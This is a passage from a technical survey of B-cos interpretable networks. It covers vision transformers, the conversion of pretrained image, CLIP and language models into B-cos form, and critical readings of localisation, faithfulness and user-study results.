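| ViT-S with stem | 74.5 | 75.7 | −1.2 |
| ViT-B with stem | 77.1 | 76.8 | +0.3 |
| ViT-L with stem | 77.8 | 77.9 | −0.1 |

The B-cos transformation lowers accuracy substantially in small transformers but hardly at all in large ones. The two largest networks with a stem match their baselines on ImageNet, which few B-cos networks of any kind do.

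The B-cos networks catch up partly because the conventional ones improve little with size. Without a stem, the conventional networks gain only 0.5 points from Base to Large. Large transformers usually benefit from more data and longer training, so the gap could reopen under those conditions. Longer training did widen the gap between the convolutional ResNet-50 and its B-cos version. The results show that B-cos ViTs can match conventional ones after 90 epochs on ImageNet, but not that they would do so at the scale of the best current models.

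Small B-cos ViTs may lack capacity. In *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, MaxOut, which gives each neuron two weight vectors, significantly improved the Tiny networks, but the benefit disappeared as the networks grew. The paper's B-cos ViTs performed at least as well as conventional ViTs in almost all configurations. However, they used features from a frozen DenseNet-121, taken after 13, 38 or 87 layers, so the full models were not trained from scratch. Böhle and colleagues advise caution about these accuracies because ViTs are very sensitive to the training procedure.

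The stem also helps B-cos networks more than conventional ones. It adds 7.3 points to the B-cos ViT-Ti and 2.7 to the ViT-L, compared with 2.3 and 2.1 for their baselines.

### Localisation with and without the stem

The grid pointing game is harder to apply to transformers than to convolutional networks. A convolutional filter covers only a small area, so most of its outputs are the same whether an image is alone or in a grid. In a ViT, each patch's representation can depend on every other patch from the first block onwards, and a grid of unrelated images is unlike anything in the training data. ViTs with positional information are also designed for inputs of a fixed size.

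Böhle and colleagues therefore used 2 × 2 grids of 448 × 448 pixels and applied the ViT to each in a sliding window of 224 × 224 pixels, moved in steps of 112 pixels. This gives nine windows per grid. The four corner windows each contain one image, and the other five overlap two or four. The test is easier than the 3 × 3 version for convolutional networks, because each grid has fewer images and the network often processes one of them alone.

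The table compares the contribution maps with Integrated Gradients on the same B-cos networks.

| Size | Map, no stem (%) | Map, with stem (%) | Integrated Gradients, no stem (%) | Integrated Gradients, with stem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 69.8 | 86.8 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| Small | 72.1 | 87.4 | 57.1 | 57.0 |
| Base | 74.6 | 86.5 | 55.2 | 57.9 |
| Large | 74.0 | 87.3 | 56.3 | 57.4 |

A stem of four convolutional layers raises the maps' scores by 12 to 17 points. Model size matters much less, so a small B-cos ViT with a stem has a better map than a large B-cos ViT without one. Integrated Gradients scored only 40% to 42% on the conventional ViTs.

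Böhle and colleagues suggest that the stem gives the first attention layers more meaningful tokens. Without it, these layers compare raw patches and may mix ones that look alike but belong to different things, such as grey fur and grey rock. The stem seems to improve W(x) itself, since Integrated Gradients scores hardly change when it is added. One would expect those scores to improve too if the stem also led the network to rely on more local evidence.

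Maps from ViTs with a stem look more coherent than the sparse, patchy maps from ViTs without one. In one example, Böhle and colleagues shifted a photograph diagonally in small steps and drew the maps of a ViT-B with and without a stem at each step. Both versions gave broadly consistent maps, but those from the network with the stem were more stable. This makes sense, since even a small shift moves parts of the object across the fixed borders between patches. However, the example uses only one photograph.

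### Comparison with attention rollout

People often explain transformers by plotting the attention weights. Attention rollout averages these weights over the heads in each layer and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. Böhle and colleagues show that this is the product for W(x) with the patch layer, the MLPs and the classifier replaced by identity matrices and the values left out. Rollout can only score whole patches, and because attention weights are never negative, it cannot show evidence against a class.

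Because rollout leaves out the classifier, it also gives the same heatmap for every class. On a 2 × 2 grid, the four images' shares of that heatmap add up to 100%, so rollout's average localisation score must be 25%, however well it reflects the attention layers. The contribution maps of the B-cos ViTs scored 45 to 62 percentage points higher. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* reports that the maps scored 2.47 times as high as rollout on average, which implies a score of about 62%. That test shrank the whole grid to 224 × 224 pixels instead of using a sliding window, so the network always processed all four images at once.

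The pixel-removal test is more informative because a heatmap can do well on it without differing between classes. Böhle and colleagues removed pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and measured the area between the two confidence curves. The area for the contribution maps was on average 1.99 times that for rollout, the best post-hoc method on these networks. This supports the claim that the missing factors carry information about the prediction.

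### The loss of the last layer

A ViT with a stem can still have a poor map if its last layer is trained with the wrong loss. *How to Probe* tested this by freezing B-cos ViTs and training only a new classification layer, using either binary cross-entropy or ordinary cross-entropy, which is more common.

| Frozen network (with stem) | Loss | Accuracy (%) | Localisation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained with labels | cross-entropy | 77.3 | 61 |
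| ViT-B, trained with labels | binary cross-entropy | 78.1 | 84 |
| ViT-S, trained without labels | cross-entropy | 73.2 | 47 |
| ViT-S, trained without labels | binary cross-entropy | 73.4 | 80 |

Ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 18, 6 and 6 give the same loss as 6, −6 and −6, so the layer can count a feature as evidence for every class without increasing the loss. Binary cross-entropy penalises such shared evidence. All four rows describe B-cos networks with the same kind of exact map, yet changing the loss of a single layer moved localisation by 23 to 33 points and barely changed accuracy.

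## Converting pretrained image models

Training a B-cos network from scratch is affordable for a ResNet, but it can cost millions of dollars for the largest current models. Arya and colleagues therefore started from the weights of conventional networks that were already trained. Their procedure, B-cosification, first rewrites a network as a B-cos network that computes exactly the same outputs. It then changes two settings and trains the network further on its original task (fine-tuning).

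### A conventional network is a B-cos network with B = 1

At B = 1, a B-cos unit is linear. If its weights also keep their original length and it keeps its bias term, it is identical to a unit in a conventional network. The remaining differences are the input encoding, the activation functions and the length of the weights.

B-cos networks take six channels per pixel, while conventional ones take three and normalise them by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose red has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A red value of 0.8 becomes (0.8 − 0.5)/0.25 = 1.2. The additional channel holds 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which becomes (0.2 − 0.5)/0.25 = −1.2. After normalisation, each additional channel is just the negative of the original one, so the first layer's weights can be split between the two:

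w′ = (w_r/2, w_g/2, w_b/2, −w_r/2, −w_g/2, −w_b/2)

With a weight of 3 on red, the original layer computes 3 × 1.2 = 3.6, and the new one computes 1.5 × 1.2 + (−1.5) × (−1.2) = 3.6.

Normalisation also removes the constant implicit in the six-channel encoding. A pixel's six entries now add up to zero, so equal weights on all of them contribute nothing. However, a pixel of exactly the average colour can no longer appear in the contribution map.

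The converted model can keep its activation functions. ReLU is MaxOut with a second weight vector of zero, so it is equally compatible with B-cos explanations. The pretrained weights are also adapted to ReLU, so removing it would needlessly damage the model. Vision transformers use GELU, which multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, and Arya and colleagues include that factor in W(x).

B-cos networks trained from scratch have weights of length 1. Rescaling pretrained weights to length 1 would make the network behave unpredictably, so Arya and colleagues kept the original lengths. The length has no effect in layers followed by batch normalisation. Some layers have no normalisation after them, but keeping the original lengths worked well in every network they tried.

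At this point the network produces the same outputs as before, and its W(x) can be drawn in colour. The pictures are still poor because the original training did not encourage alignment.

### The effect of B and the biases

The next step is to raise B to 2 and remove the biases. Both changes alter the outputs, so the network needs fine-tuning. Arya and colleagues tested the changes on an ImageNet ResNet-18, which they fine-tuned for 90 epochs and scored on 3 × 3 grids.

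| ResNet-18 | Accuracy (%) | Localisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional original | 69.6 | 21.4 |
| B = 1, no biases | 70.6 | 33.9 |
| B = 2, with biases | 71.2 | 47.2 |
| B = 2, no biases | 71.5 | 87.6 |
| B-cos, from scratch | 68.5 | 87.4 |

Both changes are needed. Removing the biases raises localisation by 12.5 points over the original and increasing B raises it by 25.8, but doing both raises it by 66.2. The two networks with B = 2 are almost equally accurate, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal that one has a far better map.

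This is likely because biases can determine much of the decision, so alignment pressure acts on weights that account for only part of it.

Arya and colleagues also tried raising B gradually. Increasing it from 1 to 2 over 5 epochs gave 71.6% accuracy and 88.1% localisation. Spreading the increase over all 90 epochs gave 70.2% and 88.8%. Accuracy was probably lower because the network had no time to adapt to the final value. Learning B during training gave the best combination, 71.8% and 89.4%, but the gain over setting B = 2 at once was small. Even B = 1.5 reached 84.3% localisation.

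Shrinking the biases gradually worked better than deleting them. With the strongest decay, accuracy was 71.6% and localisation was 91.2%, compared with 87.6% localisation for immediate removal. But decay only pushes the biases towards zero, and any that stay nonzero make the map incomplete. For their main experiments, Arya and colleagues chose the simplest version, in which they set B to 2, set all biases to zero, and fine-tuned the model.

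### Twelve converted networks

They applied this recipe to twelve ImageNet classifiers. In the table, "ViTc" means a vision transformer with a convolutional stem, and the last column shows how many epochs of fine-tuning each model needed to match a B-cos network trained from scratch for 90 epochs.

| Network | Original (%) | Converted (%) | Against original (points) | Against B-cos from scratch (points) | Epochs to match |
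|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 71.5 | +1.7 | +2.8 | 29 |
| ResNet-50 v1 | 76.1 | 76.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 | 46 |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 80.9 | 77.3 | −3.6 | +1.4 | 10 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 76.3 | +1.9 | +2.7 | 18 |
| ViT-Ti | 70.3 | 69.3 | −1.0 | +9.3 | 10 |
| ViT-S | 74.4 | 75.2 | +0.8 | +6.0 | 10 |
| ViT-B | 75.3 | 75.3 | 0.0 | +0.9 | 57 |
| ViT-L | 75.8 | 75.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | 66 |
| ViTc-Ti | 72.6 | 72.3 | −0.3 | +5.0 | 10 |
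| ViTc-S | 75.7 | 76.0 | +0.3 | +1.5 | 32 |
| ViTc-B | 76.8 | 76.7 | −0.1 | −0.4 | never |
| ViTc-L | 77.9 | 77.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 | never |

The converted networks are on average 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch. Three small transformers that did badly when trained from scratch account for about two thirds of that advantage, and the average over the other nine networks is 1.0 point. Conversion is on average 5.2 times faster than training from scratch, but this average covers only the ten converted networks that matched the accuracy of their from-scratch counterparts. It also leaves out the training of the original network, which is reasonable if a pretrained one is already available.

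Five of the twelve converted models are more accurate than their conventional originals, one is equally accurate and six are less accurate. On average, the readable maps come with almost no loss of accuracy.

However, the original networks did not get the same extra training. The converted ResNet-18 was trained for 90 more epochs than the original, using a different optimiser. The experiments on B provide a partial control. At B = 1 without biases, which is close to a conventional network, fine-tuning alone raised accuracy from 69.6% to 70.6%, so about half of the improvement came without any increase in B. A conventional ResNet-18 that kept its biases and trained for the same 90 epochs would be a better baseline.

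The two versions of ResNet-50 show the same problem. They have the same architecture, but v2 was trained for longer and with stronger augmentation. Fine-tuning narrows the accuracy gap between them from 4.8 points to 0.8. It seems to pull both towards about 77%, which improves v1 but lowers v2 by 3.6 points. A stronger starting point helps, as Arya and colleagues conclude, but mostly by saving time, since v2 needed 10 epochs to match the B-cos ResNet-50 and v1 needed 46. The 3.6-point loss matters more to someone who already has the best available version of a network.

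The evidence on localisation is less ambiguous. Conversion raised the localisation scores of the networks' own linear maps by 33 to 71 points, to about the level of B-cos networks trained from scratch. For ResNet-50 v1 and DenseNet-121, the maps also scored higher than six post-hoc methods applied to the original networks, including GradCAM and Integrated Gradients. Arya and colleagues show examples in which the maps already resembled those of ordinary B-cos networks after one epoch, and suggest that conventional networks may be closer to interpretable ones than people had thought.

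### CLIP and maps for any phrase

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training on images with captions brings the embeddings of matching pairs close together. To classify an image, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training examples of the classes.

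A linear map is especially useful here. If the image embedding is e = W(x)x and the text embedding t has length 1, the score is

tᵀe / ‖e‖ = (tᵀW(x) / ‖e‖) x

The expression in brackets is a row of weights on the pixels, so a user can get a contribution map for any phrase, even one that nobody chose as a class in advance.

Arya and colleagues converted a CLIP model with a ResNet image encoder, using far less data and computing power than CLIP's original training. They describe the converted model's zero-shot accuracy as competitive with the original's on a variety of datasets. The converted model also did better than a simpler approach that keeps an existing B-cos classifier unchanged and fits a linear layer to map its features to CLIP's embeddings. The colour pictures of W(x) show far more detail than GradCAM, which people often use to explain CLIP.

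A map is more concentrated when it explains the embedding of the most similar position than when it explains the embedding of the whole image. The encoder computes an embedding for each position in the image and then pools them, roughly by taking a weighted average. For example, an image might have four positions, one on a dog with a similarity of 0.9 to the word "dog" and three on the background with 0.3 each. With a plain average and no rescaling, the score is 0.45, and half of it comes from the background. The map for the average has to include the background's contribution, so it spreads over the whole picture. The map for the most similar position shows only what went into that position, which is mostly the dog.

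However, the sharper map explains only why one position matches the word, whereas the classification depends on the pooled embedding. If the background supplies half the score, the diffuse map is the accurate account of the decision.

The recipe did less well on SigLIP2, a newer CLIP-like model from Google. In *Align Once to Explain*, Maser, Gairola and colleagues (2026) applied it to SigLIP2 with a vision transformer as the image encoder, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.1% to 61.0%. Their own method, ALOE, reached 77.2%.

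### Copying the original's features

ALOE converts the layers in much the same way as B-cosification, with B = 2, no biases and unnormalised weights. The difference is in the training. The original network stays frozen as a teacher, and the converted copy, the student, learns to reproduce its features on unlabelled images. The loss has three parts:

- 1 − cosine between the final embeddings of teacher and student
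- 1 − cosine between their token features at one third, two thirds and the full depth of the network
- a penalty when the student's weight matrices differ in size from the teacher's

The penalty stops the weights from growing without limit in long training runs, which the cosines alone would not prevent because they ignore length.

Matching intermediate features improves accuracy substantially. When Maser and colleagues matched only the final embedding of SigLIP2, average accuracy across their test datasets was 75.5%. Also matching the last layer's tokens raised it to 77.9%, and adding tokens from two thirds of the way through the network raised it to 85.2%. Matching every layer was no better than matching three.

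*Align Once to Explain* tested three ViT-B networks: a supervised classifier, SigLIP2, and DINOv3, which Meta trained on images without labels. It measured accuracy by training a linear classifier on each frozen network's features. The figures below are for ImageNet and come from the paper's supplement, with localisation measured on 2 × 2 grids.

| Network | Original accuracy (%) | B-cosification (%) | ALOE (%) | Best post-hoc localisation on original (%) | ALOE map localisation (%) |
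|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.2 | 77.7 | 81.1 | 55.8 | 82.5 |
| SigLIP2 | 84.2 | 75.1 | 83.8 | 54.4 | 81.0 |
| DINOv3 | 84.4 | 73.6 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 82.7 |

ALOE loses at most 0.4 points here, and the larger versions of SigLIP2 and DINOv3 lose 0.1 to 0.3. ALOE's students have essentially the same architecture as B-cosified networks, so the large losses under the older recipe came from the training rather than the B-cos layers. This is the best evidence so far that a strong modern network can have a readable map and lose almost no classification accuracy.

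The size of ALOE's advantage over B-cosification is less certain, because the main paper and its supplement give different figures. For the supervised network, the main paper reports 71.8% for B-cosification, which makes ALOE's gain 9.2 points, compared with 3.5 in the supplement. The abstract quotes the larger gain. For DINOv3, the gain is 4.9 points in the main paper and 10.4 in the supplement. Maser's page for the released models, *ALOE*, gives averages for B-cosification that match the supplement.

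The DINOv3 comparison also changes two things at once, because Maser and colleagues fine-tuned the B-cosified version on ImageNet labels. Training a network to name ImageNet's classes does little to preserve details that distinguish one car model from another. On a dataset of car models, the B-cosified version reached 50.9% accuracy, while the original and the ALOE version both reached 94.5%.

### How much data, and what gets lost

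ALOE can convert a good pretrained network with surprisingly few images. With 15 million, the SigLIP2 student reached 83.8% on ImageNet, and with 15,000 it still reached 82.8%. Maser and colleagues compare this with the roughly 10 billion images used to train SigLIP2 and call ALOE 100 to 1,000 times more data-efficient than training from scratch. But the student starts with the teacher's weights, which already reflect training on those billions of images, so the result doesn't show that a B-cos network can learn from less data.

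Some of the losses also don't show up in classification results. In a test of matching points between two photographs of the same indoor scene, DINOv3 was within 5 pixels for 35.9% of points, its ALOE version for 26.5%, and B-cosification for 10.4%. Relative depth error rose from 0.25 for DINOv3 to 0.30 for ALOE, compared with 0.46 for B-cosification. Fine spatial detail seems harder to preserve than the information needed to name an object. For the later *ALOEv2 (multi-resolution DINOv3)*, Maser fine-tuned the DINOv3 students for another 30,000 steps and reports substantial improvements in both point matching and depth estimation.

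### Testing the converted maps

Part of the improvement in localisation again comes from the network rather than the explanation method. When Maser and colleagues applied post-hoc methods to the ALOE version of DINOv3, three of them, including Integrated Gradients, scored up to about 30 points higher than on the original model and came close to the contribution maps. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers and the best method on the original models, did not improve.

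They also removed 16 × 16 blocks of pixels, starting with those each method rated most important. The class probability fell faster with the contribution maps than with AttnLRP or Integrated Gradients on both DINOv3 and SigLIP2. LIME did best on SigLIP2, but it has the same kind of advantage in this test as occlusion had in the CoDA experiments.

In a user study, 41 people each saw 50 pairs of heatmaps for DINOv3 and chose the heatmap in each pair that better helped them understand the prediction. In a statistical model fitted to their choices, the contribution maps had a 63.5% chance of being preferred to Integrated Gradients, 70.2% to AttnLRP and 85.3% to LIME. People's preferences cannot establish which explanation is accurate, however, and LIME, the least popular method, had the best pixel-removal result on a different network, SigLIP2.

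Some of the ALOE maps are diffuse and cover the background. Maser and colleagues suggest that these maps reveal shortcuts in the model, since they follow its computation exactly. This explanation is plausible, and one could test it by replacing the background and seeing whether the prediction changes.

The maps are still incomplete, because Maser and colleagues kept the positional embeddings. They also kept the special tokens that some networks add to the image patches. These tokens start as the same learned numbers for every photograph, so they act as a further bias that a map of the pixels leaves out.

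Maser and colleagues also connected the converted SigLIP2 encoder to a language model, Gemma-9B, which wrote descriptions of photographs. For a picture of a man playing tennis, the maps for the words "man" and "racket" highlighted the right regions. For other pictures, the maps did not match the words. Because the language model was conventional, AttnLRP had to carry each word's score back to the image encoder before the B-cos map could be applied. The mismatches could come from AttnLRP, from spurious associations in the model, or from words that the model predicted from the preceding text without using the image.

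## B-cos language models

Wang and colleagues converted language models much as others had converted image networks. Most of their experiments use BERT, which processes a whole text at once and is well suited to classification. They also converted DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and RoBERTa, which has the same basic design but better training.

B-cos language models were tested on three tasks: sorting news articles by topic (AG News), telling positive film reviews from negative ones (IMDB), and detecting toxic posts on social media (HateXplain).

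### From pixels to tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in a table. In BERT, each embedding has 768 entries. The embeddings take the place of the pixels, so W(x) gives each embedding entry a contribution, and a token's score is the sum of its entries' contributions.

Here is a made-up example with two entries per token, for the class "toxic".

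| Token | Embedding | Weights in W(x) | Contributions | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "you" | (0.5, 1) | (0.4, −0.1) | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.1 |
| "fool" | (1, −0.5) | (2, 1) | (2, −0.5) | 1.5 |

The scores add up to the logit, 1.6. Another common score for a token is the length of its contribution vector, which is 2.06 for "fool" and 0.22 for "you". Lengths are never negative, so they cannot show evidence against a class, and they don't add up to the logit. Wang and colleagues found that sums also did better in their faithfulness tests.

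BERT also uses positional embeddings. The maps of some B-cos vision transformers left out the contribution of these embeddings. Wang and colleagues instead explain the sum of the word and position embeddings, so their map includes the contribution of position, but a word's score can then come partly from where it appears in the text.

In an image network, a person can view the weights directly because they correspond to colours. The entries of a word embedding have no such meaning, so a person can read only the token scores. Alignment can therefore help the reader only indirectly, by changing which tokens receive the contributions.

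### Biases, activation functions and training

Attention is dynamic linear for text, as it is for images, so it needs no special treatment. Wang and colleagues removed the bias terms and kept GELU inside the network, as in the converted vision transformers.

Wang and colleagues removed the activation functions from the final classification layers. Writing a sigmoid or tanh as a weight times its input requires dividing its output by that input. At an input of 0.001 the sigmoid is about 0.5, so the weight would be about 500, and at −0.001 it would be about −500. For tanh the weight approaches 1 near zero, but a computer still has to divide one tiny number by another. When they kept the biases and these functions, the explanations became numerically unstable and accuracy on HateXplain fell by a point.

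The recipe for image models starts from a network that can already do its task. BERT was pretrained only to fill in missing words, so it needs fine-tuning for classification anyway. Wang and colleagues convert the model first, then train it for the task and align its weights in a single run with a binary cross-entropy loss.

B-cos BERT uses B = 1.5 for AG News and HateXplain and B = 1.25 for IMDB, lower than the usual 2 for images. The paper reports a loss of about 1 point of accuracy on AG News and HateXplain, but another of its tables implies a loss of about 2 points on HateXplain, from 80.8% for conventional BERT to 78.6% for B-cos BERT. On IMDB, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.0%, which means about 50% more errors.

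### Removing words and joining texts

Wang and colleagues tested faithfulness in three ways. Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted class's probability falls when the tokens that the explanation rates most important are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those tokens remain, so lower is better. If the probability is 95% for the full text, 35% without the important tokens and 97% with only those tokens, comprehensiveness is 60 points and sufficiency is −2.

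The third test adapts the grid pointing game to text. It replaces the grid of images with two joined texts of different classes, such as a sports report and a technology report. Both texts have the same length, and their order is random. Spreading attribution evenly across them scores 50%.

The table gives comprehensiveness and pointing scores for BERT. The post-hoc methods explain the conventional model. Sequential Integrated Gradients adapts Integrated Gradients to text. Shapley sampling averages the effect of adding a token to random subsets of the others, and DecompX tracks each token's contribution through the layers.

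| Explanation | Comprehensiveness: AG News | IMDB | HateXplain | Pointing (%): AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 24.4 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Input×Gradient | 15.3 | 18.3 | 19.2 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 47.2 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | 27.0 | 29.3 | 37.3 | 64.8 | 59.1 | 66.4 |
| LIME | 45.0 | 51.5 | 22.6 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 57.6 |
| Shapley sampling | 44.0 | 58.3 | 44.9 | 82.9 | 71.3 | 67.2 |
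| DecompX | 52.2 | 57.9 | 44.9 | 84.5 | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| B-cos map | 64.2 | 74.2 | 59.7 | 87.9 | 70.4 | 77.6 |

The B-cos map had the best comprehensiveness on all three datasets, by 12 to 16 points. It also had the best sufficiency, at −1.3, −2.9 and −4.9. The negative values mean that the B-cos models were more confident with only the important tokens than with the full input.

Wang and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they describe the B-cos explanations as consistently more faithful. Shapley sampling did slightly better in the pointing game on IMDB, and DecompX did better on AG News with RoBERTa (90.4% against 86.6%). Wang and colleagues also tested conventional models trained with an extra loss meant to improve explanations. On HateXplain, two post-hoc methods applied to a RoBERTa trained this way had higher comprehensiveness than the B-cos map of the RoBERTa converted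 to B-cos.

A bigger problem, as in the image tests, is that the rows of the table describe different networks. If a model relies on only a few words, removing them will hurt its predictions badly, and any decent explanation will score well on comprehensiveness. Wang and colleagues also tested Input×Gradient on B-cos BERT, where its comprehensiveness on HateXplain was 44.9, compared with 19.2 on the conventional model. The B-cos map scored 59.7, so nearly two thirds of its advantage over Input×Gradient on the conventional model comes from the change of network. If Shapley sampling gained just 15 points from the same change, it would match the B-cos map. The pointing game is more favourable to W(x), because Input×Gradient scored only 53.6% even on the B-cos model.

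### Five raters

Wang and colleagues also asked people to judge the explanations. They randomly picked 50 texts from AG News and 50 from HateXplain for which the B-cos and conventional models made the same prediction. Five annotators rated the B-cos explanations and those of three strong post-hoc methods. They gave each explanation one score from 1 to 5 for how easily they could understand the model's reasoning from it, and another for how closely it matched the reasoning a person would use.

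The B-cos explanations scored highest on both scales, and the differences were statistically significant after a correction for six comparisons. In one news example, Shapley sampling gave the highest importance to a marker that BERT's input format adds between or after texts, while DecompX highlighted many irrelevant words.

Only five people rated the explanations, and an accurate explanation should get a low agreement score when the model uses a word for a bad reason. Still, the ratings show that the B-cos maps are readable, which researchers had mostly inferred from localisation scores in the image studies.

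The token scores are harder to read when meaning depends on a phrase. Wang and colleagues found that "not good" usually gets a sensible total, but that "good" within it sometimes counts for the predicted sentiment and sometimes against it. For example, scores of −2.0 for "not" and 1.2 for "good" give the same total as −0.3 and −0.5. Either pair can exactly describe the model's computation, but neither shows that "not" reverses "good". Other attribution methods have the same problem. Wang and colleagues recommend token explanations for tasks where particular words carry the evidence, but advise against relying on them for multi-step reasoning.

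### A larger B highlights fewer words

A series of B-cos BERT models shows the effect of B on HateXplain. Entropy measures how widely the attribution spreads over the tokens. The last column gives the number of tokens that would produce the same entropy if they shared the attribution equally, assuming that Wang and colleagues used natural logarithms.

| B | Accuracy (%) | Comprehensiveness | Pointing (%) | Entropy | Equivalent tokens |
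|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 3.09 | 22 |
| 1.25 | 79.2 | 59.0 | 77.3 | 2.79 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 78.1 | 59.6 | 77.8 | 2.58 | 13 |
| 1.75 | 77.4 | 59.2 | 77.7 | 2.35 | 10 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 54.4 | 76.8 | 2.28 | 10 |
| 2.25 | 70.4 | 35.8 | 76.7 | 1.98 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 73.6 | 27.1 | 77.3 | 1.89 | 7 |

Accuracy falls by up to 8.8 points from its peak, far more than it did on CIFAR-10. Comprehensiveness collapses above B = 2, which Wang and colleagues attribute to sparse explanations. When most tokens score near zero, their order is almost arbitrary, so the map no longer shows which to remove next.

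Part of the sparsity comes from GELU. At B = 2.5 some B-cos units produce strongly negative outputs, and GELU multiplies these by almost zero, which removes their paths from W(x).

The models with a large B also make worse predictions. About 60% of HateXplain's posts are labelled toxic, and the model with B = 2.5 favoured that label. It also attributed more of its output to the markers at the start and end of each text, which have no meaning. These markers appear in every text, so they probably substitute for a bias term, much as photo edges did in some image networks.

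One post from HateXplain shows what can go wrong. The writer complains that America is "so racist that they think asians are smarter than blacks and hispanics", and the correct label is "not toxic". "Racist" is an accusation against a country, "they think" attributes the comparison to other people, "smarter than" states it, and "asians", "blacks" and "hispanics" name the groups involved. A person needs most of these words together to see that the post is a complaint about racism.

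The B-cos models called the post toxic, with the credit going mainly to "blacks". Wang and colleagues then replaced that word with "whites".

| B | Confidence in "toxic" (%) | After the replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9 | 53.9 |
| 1.5 | 92.5 | 8.9 |
| 2.5 | 99.7 | 6.8 |

At B = 1.5 and B = 2.5, one word decides the model's answer about the post. The map shows this accurately, even though the answer is wrong.

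The same thing happened across the posts containing the word "black". Annotators had labelled 49.0% of them toxic. Conventional BERT predicted "toxic" for 52.9%, and the B-cos models for 59.8% at B = 1, 56.9% at B = 1.5 and 73.5% at B = 2.5. These percentages fit a set of 102 posts, so B = 1.5 flagged only about four more posts than conventional BERT, while B = 2.5 flagged about 21 more. A readable map makes this kind of fault easier to find, but raising B to 2.5, which is supposed to make the map more readable, also made the fault worse. Wang and colleagues recommend a smaller B when the training data may be biased.

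### Training and explanation costs

B-cos explanations take little time and memory to compute. On IMDB reviews, with one Nvidia H100 processor, each took 0.08 seconds and 2.8 gigabytes of memory. DecompX took 0.76 seconds and 48 gigabytes, LIME 6.8 seconds, Shapley sampling 37 seconds and Sequential Integrated Gradients 67 seconds.

Training is also fast for models of this size. An epoch of B-cos BERT took about 40 minutes on AG News, 10 on IMDB and 5 on HateXplain, and each model needed five epochs. The table compares ways to produce a B-cos BERT for IMDB. The last column counts training steps up to the best result on held-out data, plus any earlier training phase.

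| Procedure | Accuracy (%) | Pointing (%) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fine-tuning | 94.1 | – | 6,700 |
| Conversion and task in one run | 91.0 | 70.7 | 4,300 |
| Task first, then conversion | 91.3 | 70.8 | 10,000 |
| Conversion with general text first, then task | 92.9 | 75.0 | 37,000 |
| B-cos from random weights | 88.3 | 60.9 | 4,300 |

The combined run reaches its best result sooner than conventional fine-tuning, but that result is 3 points lower. Training the converted model on 25,000 Wikipedia sentences for 20 epochs before the task closes almost two thirds of this gap and improves the pointing score. This suggests that much of the gap on IMDB comes from too little training after the conversion. For a model as small as BERT, the extra training seems worthwhile.

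### Models that generate text

Besides BERT, which classifies text, Wang and colleagues converted two models that generate text by predicting the next token, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. They used B = 1.1, close to the linear case of B = 1, and did not convert the final layer, which scores the vocabulary. They trained the models on 500,000 and 4 million sentences of web text.

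The reported perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 3.10 for GPT-2 and 3.04 for its B-cos version, and 2.51 for Llama and 2.64 for its B-cos version. GPT-2 small's actual perplexity on such text is above 20, so the reported figures are almost certainly logarithms. If so, conversion lowered GPT-2's perplexity by about 6% and raised Llama's by about 14%. The test sentences came from the same collection as the extra training text, which favours the converted models.

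To test the explanations, Wang and colleagues used sentences in which a known word determines the right continuation. In "Katherine can't help herself", for instance, "Katherine" is the evidence for "herself" over "himself". An explanation scores 1 if it ranks that word first, 1/2 if second, and so on.

On nine kinds of grammatical sentence, the B-cos maps of GPT-2 averaged 0.756, slightly above the 0.739 of the best earlier method, but they were the best on only two of the nine. For sentences like "Even Suzanne has really joked around", they scored 0.46, below the 0.61 of a random ranking. The Llama maps averaged 0.70, against 0.62 for occlusion, but the two strongest methods for GPT-2 were not available for Llama. At finding the evidence for which of two people receives an object, the Llama maps scored 0.99 and occlusion scored 0.48.

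These results show that the conversion works on small generative models for explaining why they produced one word rather than another. A long answer consists of hundreds of such choices, each with its own map, and later choices depend on words the model has already written. The map for the last word can attribute it mostly to the word before it, without showing why the model produced that earlier word.

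*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead describes a model that routes every prediction through a layer of explicit concepts just before the output. The paper argues against building on models that write one token at a time, partly because concepts often span several tokens and partly because attribution in such models has no natural input to represent missing information. A bias-free B-cos model does map a zero input to a zero output, but no text has embeddings of zero.

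### The exact maps of ordinary language models

Golden obtained nearly exact linear maps of ordinary language models by holding the non-linear factors fixed for one input text. These models were far larger than the B-cos models, up to a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

He studied these maps with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions and ranks them by strength. A few pairs dominated, so the models operate in very few dimensions for any one text. Many of the strongest directions decoded into words related to the most likely next token. The same analysis works for each layer, so it can show where in the network these meanings emerge.

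This makes the maps partly readable. Some output directions have to point towards the predicted word, because the matrix turns the input into that prediction. But knowing that a direction means something like the predicted word does not tell a reader which words in the prompt led to the prediction.

Wang and colleagues compared conventional BERT with the B-cos version on HateXplain by extracting W(x)x from both.

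| Model and explanation | Accuracy (%) | Comprehensiveness | Pointing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional BERT, Shapley sampling | 80.8 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
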